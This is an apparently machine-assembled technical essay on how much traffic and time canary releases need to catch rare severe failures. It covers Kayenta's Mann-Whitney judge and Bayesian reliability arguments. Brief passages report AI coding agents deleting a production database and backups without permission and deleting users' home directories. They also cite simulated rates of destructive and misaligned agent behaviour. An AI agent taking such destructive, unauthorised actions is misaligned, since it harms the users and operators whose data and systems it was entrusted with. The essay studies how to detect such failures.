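# Statistical power of canary releases to detect rare severe model failures

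## What a canary release is and what it compares

In a canary release, the operator of a piece of software sends a small share of live traffic to a new version for a limited time, leaves the rest on the old version, and compares the two before deciding whether to give everyone the new one. The small share is called the canary, and the rest is the control. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) traces the name to the physiologist John Scott Haldane, who proposed in 1913 that miners take a caged canary underground to detect dangerous gases.

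Operators use canary releases because a test environment never quite matches production, so some defects appear only with real users. The method works very well for a defect that breaks one request in five, but it is much less clear how well it can detect a severe failure that affects one request in a million. That depends on the statistical power of the comparison, which is roughly the chance that it raises an alarm when something is wrong. For rare failures, this chance can be small even when the operator follows the standard advice exactly.

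### How a canary runs

Davidovič and Beyer describe a shared service at Google that evaluates hundreds of thousands of production changes a day. A rollout tool first installs the change on part of the system, then sends the service a request naming the canary, the control and the period to compare. The service fetches measurements for both groups and runs a set of checks, for instance that the canary's crash rate is not significantly greater than the control's. It returns PASS or FAIL, and one failed check is enough for a FAIL. After a PASS, the tool can give the new version more traffic (promotion). After a FAIL, it can restore the old version (rollback) or call in a human. Operators outside Google can run much the same sequence with open-source tools such as Kayenta.

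Two design choices in Google's service matter for rare failures. The checks test only whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control, not whether either version is healthy in absolute terms, so a fault common to both versions passes. The service also reports no confidence score or p-value, so that rollout tools need no logic for interpreting one. As a result, a rollout tool cannot distinguish a PASS based on five minutes of data, the practical minimum, from one based on a week.

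The canary and the control should run at the same time. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's site reliability engineering workbook, warns against replacing the old version outright and comparing behaviour before and after, because time is one of the largest sources of change in any metric. If the release happens on a Monday, for example, the comparison may be between a weekend and a working day.

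In the chapter's worked example, a sample web application is configured to fail 20% of requests. Serving that version to 5% of traffic instead of all of it reduces the overall error rate from 20% to 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%. This dilution also makes the fault harder to see, because an operator who watches only the service-wide error rate sees 1%, which could have many causes. Comparing the error rates by version exposes the fault, since the canary fails 20% of its requests and the control fails hardly any.

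### Power, false alarms and exposures

An exposure is one chance for the new version to fail. Depending on the service, it may be a request, a conversation or a user. *n* is the number of exposures the canary has served. The failure rate, *p*, is the probability that one exposure ends in the failure being studied.

A comparison can raise a false alarm or miss a new version that is worse. The false alarm rate is the probability that the test raises an alarm when the new version is no worse than the old. Power is the probability that it raises an alarm when the new version is worse by a stated amount. A claim about power means very little without that amount.

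Suppose the old version fails one request in 1,000, requests fail independently, and the operator rolls back if any of the first 20 canary requests fails. A new version exactly as good as the old one would be rolled back with probability 1 − 0.999²⁰, so the false alarm rate is about 2%. Against the workbook's broken version, which fails 20% of requests, the power is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or 98.8%, so 20 requests are ample. Against a version that fails 1% of requests, ten times the old rate, the power drops to 18%. A version with the old one's ordinary errors plus one additional catastrophic failure per million requests would also be rolled back about 2% of the time, so the 20 requests provide practically no information about the catastrophic failure.

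An operator can increase power by making the rule stricter, but this also causes more false alarms. Google notes that too strict a definition of acceptable behaviour rejects good releases, while too loose a definition lets bad ones through. False alarms also gradually make people stop trusting the tool. Davidovič and Beyer report incidents in which users disregarded a canary failure and pushed a broken release.

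### Size, duration and the choice of metrics

The workbook recommends a canary large enough, and long enough, to be representative of the full deployment, but gives no formula for its size. A handful of queries does not provide a useful signal when a service's queries vary a lot, but a service with homogeneous requests needs less traffic. Time of day matters because performance defects typically appear only under heavy load, so a canary at a quiet hour will probably miss them. The share of successful queries settles quickly, whereas measuring queue length may require a longer run or a larger canary. A metric should not cover a longer period than the canary itself, because an errors-per-hour figure read during a 30-minute canary can include errors from before the canary began.

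Google advises ranking candidate metrics by how well they indicate problems that users would notice and keeping the top few, "perhaps no more than a dozen", because somebody has to define acceptable behaviour for each metric and keep the definition up to date. A short list also limits false alarms. If twelve independent checks each have a 2% false alarm rate and any one of them can fail the release, a harmless version fails about 22% of the time (1 − 0.98¹²). However, a short list of general health measures is unlikely to include the one measurement that would detect a particular rare, severe failure.

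If a team runs only one canary at a time, as Google strongly advises, frequent releases limit how long each canary can run. A team that releases daily cannot run each one for a week, and a team that releases 20 times a day has at most 72 minutes for each. The workbook's partial remedy is to run the canary in stages. The first stage is small and judged on the clearest signals, such as crashes and failed requests. The next is larger and allows finer judgements.

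Google suggests that once a team has a record of past canaries, it can set the parameters from typical failure rates in that record instead of from hypothetical worst cases. This is sensible for ordinary defects and saves a lot of modelling. It deserves some caution for rare failures, because it tunes the canary to the kinds of failure that earlier canaries caught, and a failure too rare to have appeared in any of them can't inform the parameters. A related limit, given in a footnote, is that the chapter's model of a canary's impact covers availability but not incidents such as a data leak.

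### Canaries for AI systems

Developers of AI products have adopted canary releases, largely because tests before release predict little about behaviour afterwards. Alenezi (2026), in *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, gives this reason for releasing models and prompts progressively, and distinguishes three methods that people often confuse. A shadow deployment feeds live traffic to the new version and logs its outputs without showing them to users. A canary serves the new version to a small fraction of users and compares quality, latency and cost. An A/B test measures effects on the business. For changes to a prompt, *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic at first and watching latency, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours.

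A fuller account comes from Nubank, a financial company with more than 100 million users. Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, describe support agents built on language models, which look up customer records and take actions such as reissuing a card. New versions go to 1–5% of traffic while the team watches four metrics:

- the self-service rate, the fraction of support needs resolved without a human;
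- the transactional net promoter score, a satisfaction measure from a survey straight after the conversation;
- the escalation rate, how often the agent hands over to a person;
- the error rate.

The team launched each variant of its card-delivery agent at a 1% share and then increased it. The resulting agent improved satisfaction by 37 percentage points and self-service by 29 over earlier variants. Changes that large are easy to detect in a modest sample.

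But all four metrics are averages or proportions, so a single terrible conversation barely changes them. A net promoter score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors. If 100,000 customers answer the survey and one of them turns from promoter to detractor, the score falls by 0.002 points, and it does not change if that customer skips the survey. Gupta and colleagues note that in banking a mishap in one case can cause significant losses. Their agents hand conversations to humans when confidence is low, a protection that does not rely on the rollout metrics.

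Even fairly widespread damage can be hard to detect in such signals. In April 2026 Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced complaints about its coding assistant to three separate changes, each affecting a different slice of traffic on its own schedule. The complaints were at first difficult to tell from normal variation in user feedback, and the company's internal use and evaluations did not initially reproduce the problems. One of the three was a bug that appeared only after a session had sat idle for more than an hour. It passed code review and several kinds of automated test, and the company needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. Anthropic promised remedies including soak periods (time under observation before a wider release) and gradual rollouts. Those should help with a fault that slightly degrades many sessions, but one that ruins a single session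 in a million produces far fewer complaints.

### Rare severe failures

A rare severe failure has a low rate per exposure but does great harm each time it happens. Because the rate is low, a small sample is unlikely to contain one. Even if the sample does, the metrics may miss it, because such failures often produce no error code, since the software has technically run as instructed.

The most concrete case is an AI agent that deletes data. In April 2026 a coding agent wiped the production database and backups of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds, without permission, according to its founder, as reported by Information Age. The OECD's incident entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), puts the resulting outage at 30 hours. A deletion that the agent's credentials allow can complete normally, so a monitor that counts failed requests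 may miss it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which proposes a canary stage that limits an agent's permissions as well as its traffic, notes that rolling back to the old configuration does not undo irreversible effects on the outside world.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated what its Codex lead, Thibault Sottiaux, called "a handful of reports" of GPT-5.6 deleting files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most commonly, the model had full access to the machine with no sandbox, tried to redefine the variable that points to the user's home directory to create a temporary folder, and deleted the home directory by mistake. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said that this happens extremely rarely and should not happen at all. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) relays rates of destructive behaviour from OpenAI's internal simulation of 0.019% for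 GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.003% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, or 19 and 3 events per 100,000. These figures are second-hand and come from simulated work, so they are weak evidence of the rate among customers, but they give a sense of scale. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that a later model, GPT-6 Astra, drew roughly half as many flags as Sol for higher-severity misaligned behaviour, a broader category.

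A chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm is a different kind of failure with the same statistical profile. The reply arrives on time, in fluent prose, with a normal success code. OpenAI tests its models for disallowed output on self-harm, and in December 2025 its coding model GPT-5.2-Codex scored 0.944 in that category, where 1 would mean no disallowed output. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests are not representative of average production traffic, so the *p* that a canary would have to detect is unknown in advance and may be far lower than the 5.6% this score implies. The data leak in Google's footnote is similar, because the web server records a successful request even when an assistant shows one customer another customer's balance.

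### A running example

For example, a service handles 10 million requests a day, and its operator sends 1% of them to a new version for one day, so the canary serves *n* = 100,000 requests. The new version has a severe fault, absent from the old one, that affects one request in a million, so *p* = 0.000001.

This is a reasonable canary by the workbook's standards. It covers a full daily cycle, including the busiest hours, and a version that failed 20% of requests would produce about 20,000 errors in it. But the severe fault produces, on average, *np* = 0.1 events. Most canaries of this size will contain no instance of it, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one would require about 3/*p* exposures, or three million requests here. If the operator promotes the version, all 10 million daily requests go to it, and the fault occurs about ten times a day.

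## How much traffic and time it takes to see a rare failure once

The figures below assume the most favourable case for a canary, in which exposures fail independently, a perfect detector records every failure, and the old version never produces the same failure, so one occurrence is enough to reject the release. Real services depart from all three assumptions, mostly in ways that make detection harder, so the figures are close to the best an operator can hope for.

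### The chance of at least one failure

A single exposure ends without the failure with probability 1 − *p*. If exposures are independent, all *n* of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one failure is the remainder:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, derive the same expression for control programs that read their inputs many times a second. They also give a simpler form. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is almost exactly −*p*, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ is almost exactly e^(−*np*), and the chance of at least one failure becomes

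1 − e^(−*np*)

In this form, the chance of seeing at least one failure depends only on *np*, the average number of failures in a canary of that size. An average of one failure gives a 63% chance of seeing any, because some canaries will contain two or three and others none. For a 95% chance, e^(−*np*) must equal 0.05, so *np* must be ln 20, or 2.996, which means the canary needs about 3/*p* exposures. A 99% chance requires about 4.6/*p* exposures.

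If a canary that is 95% likely to reveal a failure runs to the end, an average of three users will therefore experience that failure. If the operator could roll back the instant the first failure appeared, exactly one user would experience it, whether the new version had 1% of the traffic or all of it. At 1%, the first failure would only take longer to appear. The smaller share helps because nobody rolls back instantly, and while people investigate, failures accumulate a hundred times more slowly than they would at full traffic.

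### From exposures to days

Dividing the required exposures by the number the canary serves each day gives the time in days:

*T* = 3 / (*p* × share × daily traffic)

For the running example, this is 3 / (0.000001 × 0.01 × 10,000,000), or 30 days. The table compares that service with a small one that handles 10,000 requests a day and sends 5% of them (500) to its canary. "Time needed" is the time required for a 95% chance of at least one failure.

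| Failure rate | Exposures needed | Large service: time needed | Large service: chance in one day | Small service: time needed | Small service: chance in one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes | over 99.9% | 6 days | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7.2 hours | over 99.9% | 60 days | 4.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 63% | 1.6 years | 0.5% |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days | 9.5% | 16 years | 0.05% |
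| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 days | 1.0% | 164 years | 0.005% |

The one-in-a-million failure has a 9.5% chance of occurring during the one-day canary in the running example. In the other 90.5% of cases, the operator sees no failure and promotes the version, and the first failure occurs 2.4 hours later on average. To have a 95% chance of seeing the failure within one day, the operator would have to send 30% of all traffic to the new version.

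The small service looks hopeless by comparison, but its failures are also fewer. At one in a million, a service with 10,000 requests a day suffers one failure every 100 days even after full release. The product of *p* and daily traffic is the number of failures per day after full release, so the time formula can also be written as

*T* = 3 / (share × failures per day after full release)

A 1% canary takes 30 days to find a failure that would happen ten times a day at full release, whatever the size of the service. It takes 300 days to find one that would happen once a day. A 1% canary is fast enough for ordinary bugs, since one that would affect 10,000 people a day shows up within an hour. But when a single failure wipes a database, the operator may care a great deal about one that would happen once a week, which a 1% canary would need nearly six years to find.

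### What a clean canary proves

If the canary finishes and nobody has seen the failure, the same equation, solved for *p*, gives the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with that result. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. Its best-known source is Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 medical journal article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations, and said it was valid for more than 30 patients.

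*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) revisits an example from the 1983 article. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. By the rule of three, the new agent's risk could be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's. An agent with the old risk would cause no reactions in 167 patients 78% of the time, so the report is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

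The running example's canary is much larger, and its limit is 3/100,000, or 300 failures a day at full traffic. Seeing no failures in the canary is therefore good evidence against a failure that would occur thousands of times a day, but very weak evidence about whether one would occur ten times a day.

The 95% confidence means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, the probability of a clean canary would have been below 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit. Calculating that probability requires a starting belief about the rate as well as the data. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that people make decisions on both kinds of "confidence", although the two have radically different meanings.

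### How far a clean canary should change an operator's mind

Let the starting belief, or prior, be a 10% chance that the new version contains the one-in-a-million defect and a 90% chance that it does not. A version with the defect passes the canary cleanly with probability 0.905, and a version without it always does. By Bayes' theorem, the chance of a defect after a clean canary is

(0.1 × 0.905) / (0.1 × 0.905 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.091

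One canary day without a failure lowers the probability of a defect from 10% to about 9.1%. Before the canary, the operator expected one failure per day after release, because there was a 10% chance of a defect that would cause ten per day. The operator should now expect 0.91. Thirty days without a failure would lower the probability of a defect to about 0.6%.

This prior is harsh because it assigns the entire 10% chance of a defect to a failure rate that the canary can barely test. If the operator instead spreads the 10% equally over the five failure rates in the table, a clean day cuts the chance of a defect to 4.8%. That result practically rules out the two most common kinds of defect, and the two rarest account for 84% of the remaining probability. I expect most real canaries to work like this, making a release considerably safer overall but leaving the rare failures about as likely as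 before.

Winkler and colleagues show how much the result depends on the choice of prior. They gave the new contrast agent a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without an event, the expected risk fell to 0.022%, about a seventh of its starting value. It fell that far because most of the prior's expected risk came from the small chance of a rate above 1%, which even 167 patients can make unlikely. With the usual priors meant to express no opinion, the upper limit for the same data ranged from 1.8% down to almost zero, depending on which one they picked.

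They also warn against using the upper limit as an estimate. The newborn daughter of one of them was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the upper limit of 3/13,000 as the test's false positive rate seems cautious, but it put her chance of having the disorder below 2%. Their best estimate of the rate put her chance at about 5%. An operator who receives the first alarming report from a detector with no previous false alarms could make the same mistake and dismiss the report too readily.

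### A version's lifetime limits what anyone can learn about it

The next version usually arrives before a longer wait would reveal a rare failure. The table uses the large service and generously assumes that each version receives all the traffic from its release until the next. The last column shows a 1% canary running for the same interval.

| Release frequency | Requests in a version's lifetime | Rarest failure with a 95% chance of appearing in that lifetime | Rarest failure with a 95% chance of appearing in a 1% canary |
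|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 70 million | 1 in 23 million | 1 in 233,000 |
| Daily | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | 1 in 33,000 |
| 20 times a day | 500,000 | 1 in 167,000 | 1 in 1,700 |

With 20 releases a day, the failure in the running example has only a 39% chance of appearing before the version that introduced it is replaced, even if every user is on that version. Later versions inherit the fault, so when the failure does appear, the change that caused it may be several releases back.

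An operator can add up the clean traffic of successive versions to test for a fault in code that none of the changes affected, but the total can't rule out a fault that the latest change introduced. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, make this point even about bug fixes. A bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they see no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time without the fix causing a failure.

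Some faults are too rare for a canary to catch in a practical amount of time. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on several large systems in which about a third of the faults caused errors only once in 5,000 years of execution. Such a fault would cause an error every six months on average in a fleet of 10,000 servers, but only once in 50 years in a canary on 100 of them.

### Published advice against the formula

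*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* recommends exposing 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours. For the large service, that means 500,000 to 2 million exposures and a 39% to 86% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once, compared with 9.5% in the running example. For the small service, it means 500 to 2,000 exposures and a 0.05% to 0.2% chance. Even with 2,000 exposures, the small service can rely on seeing only failures that affect at least one request in about 670.

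The advice is sensible for catching drops in quality that pre-release tests missed. But a canary's power also depends on traffic, so an operator can't calculate it from a percentage and a duration alone. The same report suggests at least 100 examples as a practical minimum for an early-stage test suite, with larger samples for riskier systems. If those examples were a random sample of real use, a perfect score would still leave an upper limit of 3% on the failure rate. Suites normally include deliberately difficult cases, so the limit doesn't strictly apply, but a hundred cases clearly can't replace millions of requests.

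Amazon's practice is closer to what is needed because it measures exposures as well as hours. Graphite's *how amazon deploys code* quotes the company's rules, under which a typical pipeline waits at least an hour after the new version reaches a single machine and at least 12 hours after it reaches the first group of regions. The pipeline can also wait for a minimum number of data points, such as 100 requests to a particular function, to make it likely that the new code has run. A hundred requests without a failure are enough for that purpose, but they don't rule out a failure rate of 3%.

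This is consistent with Google's remark that detecting key critical conditions does not take a terribly large canary. A crash on startup or a broken login page has a failure rate near 100%, so a few requests reveal it. The canary size needed depends on how often a failure occurs, not on how severe it is.

### Software too reliable to test

Engineers of aircraft and nuclear plants faced a more extreme form of this problem decades ago, when they asked whether testing could show that a program is reliable enough to trust with lives. Butler and Finelli, both at NASA, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so testing a single copy until it fails would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would take 114 years. A reliable estimate needs more than one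 failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

One of several ways they considered to avoid such long tests is to keep testing and fixing the program, then extrapolate from the improvement. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as its programmers removed six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. Littlewood and Strigini found the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Testing finds frequent faults early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less.

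An operator can also estimate a rare failure rate by multiplying two higher rates, each measurable with a modest sample. If a model produces a dangerous output once in 1,000 requests and a separate filter misses one dangerous output in 1,000, users should see a dangerous output once in a million requests. The multiplication is valid only if the filter's miss rate is no higher on the dangerous outputs that this model produces. Butler and Finelli analyse the equivalent assumption for redundant flight software, where several teams write the same program and the system takes a vote. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 independently written versions processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict. To check that joint failures are as rare as the multiplication implies, the operator has to observe them directly, which takes as large a sample as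 measuring the rare rate without multiplying.

Testing can take much less time if a system receives inputs rarely in use but can process test inputs quickly. If the aviation requirement applied to a system that receives one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the expected test time would drop from 1.14 million years to 1.32 years. Butler and Finelli caution that deciding whether each answer is correct often takes much longer than producing it.

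Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts from a particular kind of complete ignorance and sees a program run for a time *t*₀ without failing should give it a probability of *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*) of surviving a further time *t*. The program therefore has an even chance of surviving as long again as it already has. To expect a median of a billion hours before the next failure, the observer must first see a billion hours without one. After 100,000 clean canary requests, the service has an even chance of handling the next 100,000 without a failure, and full traffic supplies that many in a little over 14 minutes. The chance of a full day without a failure at that traffic is 1%.

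Almost no operator knows so little about a new version of a working service, so the 1% is far too pessimistic as a forecast. But it shows how little of an operator's confidence can come from the canary itself. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an observer who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only a thousand essentially has to believe in that median before the test begins.

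Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper is known for setting a numerical limit on what testing can show, often quoted as a failure probability of one in 10,000 or 100,000 per demand. They reject this reading in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). The failure probability that testing can support depends on the system, the available evidence and the money for testing, and cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests possible. Such tests are convincing only if the simulation and the program that checks the system's outputs can be trusted.

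### Adding evidence from before the canary

The main reply to these arguments is that nobody releases software on the strength of operational testing alone. Code review, earlier tests and experience with similar systems all provide evidence, and a Bayesian calculation can combine it with clean operation. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, use this to explain how certification of aircraft software can work at all. Let *F* be the probability, judged from that evidence, that the software is entirely free of the relevant kind of fault. The probability of *n* exposures without a failure is then

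*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

where *p* is the failure rate if there is a fault. The second term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but the first does not depend on *n*. If *F* is 0.99, the chance of a failure-free lifetime is at least 99%, however many flights the aircraft make. Testing could never supply such a guarantee by itself, since flight tests before certification may number about a thousand and the Airbus A320 series alone had flown more than 62 million times.

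Failure-free operation is then needed only in case there is a fault. Rushby and colleagues propose doing this in steps, in which a thousand test flights justify six months with a small fleet, and those six months justify a larger one. They conservatively assume the value of *p* that gives the most pessimistic prediction.

The same method applies to a staged rollout. With *F* = 0.9 and the running example's 100,000 clean requests, the worst-case probability of another 100,000 without a failure is 97.4%. It falls to 92.7% for the next million requests and to 90.5% for a full day at 10 million, barely above the 90% that the operator assumed at the start. Increasing traffic tenfold after a clean stage is therefore much riskier than repeating the stage, and going straight from 1% of traffic to all of it makes almost no use of the canary's results. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when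 Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work that develops this stepwise approach for self-driving cars, tying each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction for a limited period ahead. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives similar worst-case predictions for more general sets of starting beliefs.

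Complete freedom from faults is a strong thing to believe about a complex system. Zhao and colleagues ask for less, namely a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε. Many different priors fit that statement, and their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the least favourable one. After *n* exposures without a failure, the probability that the rate is below a chosen bound *p* is at least

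θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

Suppose an operator is 90% sure that the severe failure affects at most one request in 10 million, and wants to be 95% sure that it affects fewer than one in a million. Under the formula, the operator needs about 830,000 clean requests, which take 8.3 days in the running example's canary instead of 30. An operator who starts only 50% sure needs 3.3 million requests, or 33 days, slightly more than under the 3/*p* rule. Prior evidence can therefore shorten the wait a lot, but only when it already provides most of the confidence. With the 90% prior, the one-day canary raises the operator's confidence from 90% to 90.8%.

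Evidence from an older version or a different setting can help in a similar way, up to a point. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a self-driving car that moves to new operating conditions after driving safely elsewhere. The assessor starts with 80% confidence and has 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions. Those scenarios alone raise confidence to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises it to about 89.9%, where it levels off.

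The prior is hard to justify. A team could point to its record, but Littlewood and Strigini show that a record builds confidence slowly. If a development process has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and the observer had no opinion of it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight good releases justify 90%, and 98 justify 99%. The team also has to know that those releases were good, but a release replaced after a day may have had a rare defect that nobody saw.

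*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) presents a conservative Bayesian analysis that allows for dependence between successive runs. In this analysis, an assessor who starts with too little evidence and insists on the most cautious reading may have to become less confident as successes accumulate, because a system that is not quite good enough could also produce a long run without failures.

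A strong prior is harder to obtain for machine learning systems because most established ways of verifying a design don't work on them. For self-driving cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on simple safety subsystems, such as a monitor that stops the vehicle. Engineers can verify these subsystems by conventional methods even when they can't verify the learned system being guarded.

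## How Kayenta reaches its verdict and what it misses

Kayenta is an open-source service for automated canary analysis that Google and Netflix released in 2018. It grew out of Netflix's internal system and usually runs as a stage in Spinnaker, an open-source deployment tool. In *Introducing Kayenta*, Kaul and Phillips describe a typical setup in which the new version and a fresh baseline run on perhaps three instances each, and a small share of traffic, for example 1%, goes to them. Kayenta fetches the metrics the operator has chosen, compares the two groups and returns a score from 0 to 100. Depending on the score, the release continues, rolls back or waits for a person to decide.

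Operators can replace the component that makes the comparison, which by default is NetflixACAJudge. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* describes this judge's rules in enough detail to calculate how it would treat a rare failure. Under those rules, a failure that affects few requests almost never changes the verdict, even when the monitoring system has recorded every instance.

### Minutes instead of requests

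Kayenta passes its judge one time series for the canary and one for the control, and the judge has no access to individual requests. A monitoring system produces these series by condensing the traffic into values such as the number of errors in each minute. An hour of one-minute data contains 60 values per group, whether the canary served 60 requests or 60 million. The sample size in the judge's statistics is therefore the number of minutes, and extra traffic helps only if it changes the values.

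Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary* recommends at least 50 points per metric for each judgement, and suggests starting with a three-hour canary judged once an hour. Duftler and Graff, two of Kayenta's engineers, put the number at about 45 in their talk *Performing automated canary analysis across a diverse set of cloud platforms*. With one-minute data, 45 points means users are exposed to the new version for about 45 minutes before the first verdict. The canary in the running example serves about 69 requests a minute, so each point summarises about 69 requests.

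Before comparing the series, the judge deals with gaps, which appear in the data as NaN ("not a number"). It removes them by default, but the operator can have it replace them with zeros. It can also remove outliers, but this is off by default.

### The Mann-Whitney test and the shift

The judge then applies the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the numbers. Suppose average latency was 110, 130 and 140 milliseconds in three canary minutes, and 100, 105 and 120 in three control minutes. Comparing every canary value with every control value gives nine pairs, and the canary is slower in eight. If the versions were equally fast, it should be slower in about half. Six values can be split into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of these would make the canary slower in at least eight pairs, so a result this lopsided would happen by chance 10% of the time. With 60 minutes on each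 side, there are 3,600 pairs, and a much smaller imbalance is convincing evidence of a difference.

The Hodges-Lehmann estimate, which is the median of all the pairwise differences, gives the size of the difference. In the example the nine differences, in order, are −10, 5, 10, 10, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, so the estimated shift is 20 milliseconds. The R Project's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests* warns against the common belief that this estimate is the difference between the two medians, which here is 130 − 105 = 25 milliseconds.

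The same ordered list gives a confidence interval, which runs from the smallest to the largest difference left after removing an equal number from each end. The Mann-Whitney test determines how many to remove, because the interval should contain every shift that the test would not reject. NAG, which publishes numerical software, calls this inverting the test. Kayenta uses a 98% interval, which operators cannot change.

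Because the method relies on the order of values, extreme values affect it very little. If the slowest canary minute had averaged 1,400 milliseconds instead of 140, the canary would still be slower in eight pairs out of nine, and the estimated shift would rise only from 20 to 25. This resistance is useful when a network glitch ruins one minute of otherwise normal data, but it is a serious drawback when a severe failure does all its damage in one minute.

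### From one metric to a verdict

The judge labels each metric Pass, High or Low. For a metric to be High, the whole confidence interval must lie above a tolerance band, which extends a quarter of the estimated shift on either side of zero. If the estimated shift is 20 milliseconds, the interval must start above 5 milliseconds. Because the band shrinks along with the shift, even a tiny difference can be labeled High if the data are steady enough. In practice the band filters out imprecisely estimated differences, although Spinnaker describes it as a dead zone for small ones.

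The size of the effect must also exceed a threshold, allowedIncrease. Size is measured by default as the canary's mean divided by the control's. Spinnaker's *Configure a canary* gives the default threshold as 1.0, so any increase is large enough unless the operator sets a higher threshold. This second condition can only prevent alarms. In one documented example, latency rises by 23% against an allowed 20%, but the metric still passes because noisy data make the interval too wide. The operator also chooses whether increases, decreases or both count as failures.

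Metrics belong to groups, and a group's score is the percentage of its metrics that pass. The overall score is a weighted average of the group scores. Spinnaker's suggested thresholds are 95 for a pass and 75 for marginal. A run that scores below 75 ends the canary at once, and the last run must reach 95 for the release to succeed. If a critical metric is High or Low by more than its own critical threshold, the overall score drops to zero regardless of the other metrics.

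### Sixty minutes with an occasional error

Suppose a severe failure does appear in the canary, and a counter records it. The metric is the number of such failures in each minute, measured over one hour. The old version never fails this way, so the control has 60 zeros, while *k* of the canary's 60 minutes contain one failure each. How large must *k* be for the judge to classify the metric as High?

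There are 60 × 60 = 3,600 pairwise differences. Each canary minute with a failure differs from all 60 control minutes by 1, so 60*k* of the differences equal 1 and the other 60(60 − *k*) equal 0. The lower end of the interval is one of these values, and for samples of this size a standard approximation gives its position in the ordered list. *Moses CI*, an online discussion of such intervals, states it for two samples of sizes *m* and *n*:

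*mn*/2 − *z* × √(*mn*(*m* + *n* + 1)/12)

For a 98% interval, *z* is 2.326. With *m* = *n* = 60, the position is 1,800 − 2.326 × 190.5, or about 1,357.

The interval excludes zero only if the 1,357th smallest difference is a 1, which requires fewer than 1,357 zeros. So 60(60 − *k*) must be below 1,357, which requires at least *k* = 38 minutes with failures. The estimated shift is then 1 and the tolerance band ends at 0.25, so the interval also lies above the band. The metric passes with failures in 37 of the 60 minutes.

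This figure is calculated from the documented rule, not measured on the running software. Correcting the formula for the thousands of tied values here lowers it to 37 minutes, and numerical rounding in the code could also change it. Kayenta can run the analysis retrospectively on stored metrics, so operators can check their own installation by adding a few artificial failures to an old series and re-running the judgement to see how many change the verdict.

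If failures arrive at random and the canary averages about one a minute, 38 minutes out of 60 will contain at least one failure. At 69 requests a minute, that is a failure rate of 1.4%, roughly 14,000 times the rate in the running example.

Much of this insensitivity comes from the interval rule rather than the Mann-Whitney test itself. With no failures in the control, the same test's ordinary p-value would be significant at the matching 2% level if only six of the 60 canary minutes contained failures (using the normal approximation with a correction for ties; an exact calculation gives seven). The p-value measures whether the few pairs that differ favour one side more than chance would explain. The interval describes the typical difference between a canary minute and a control minute, which is zero until most canary minutes contain a failure.

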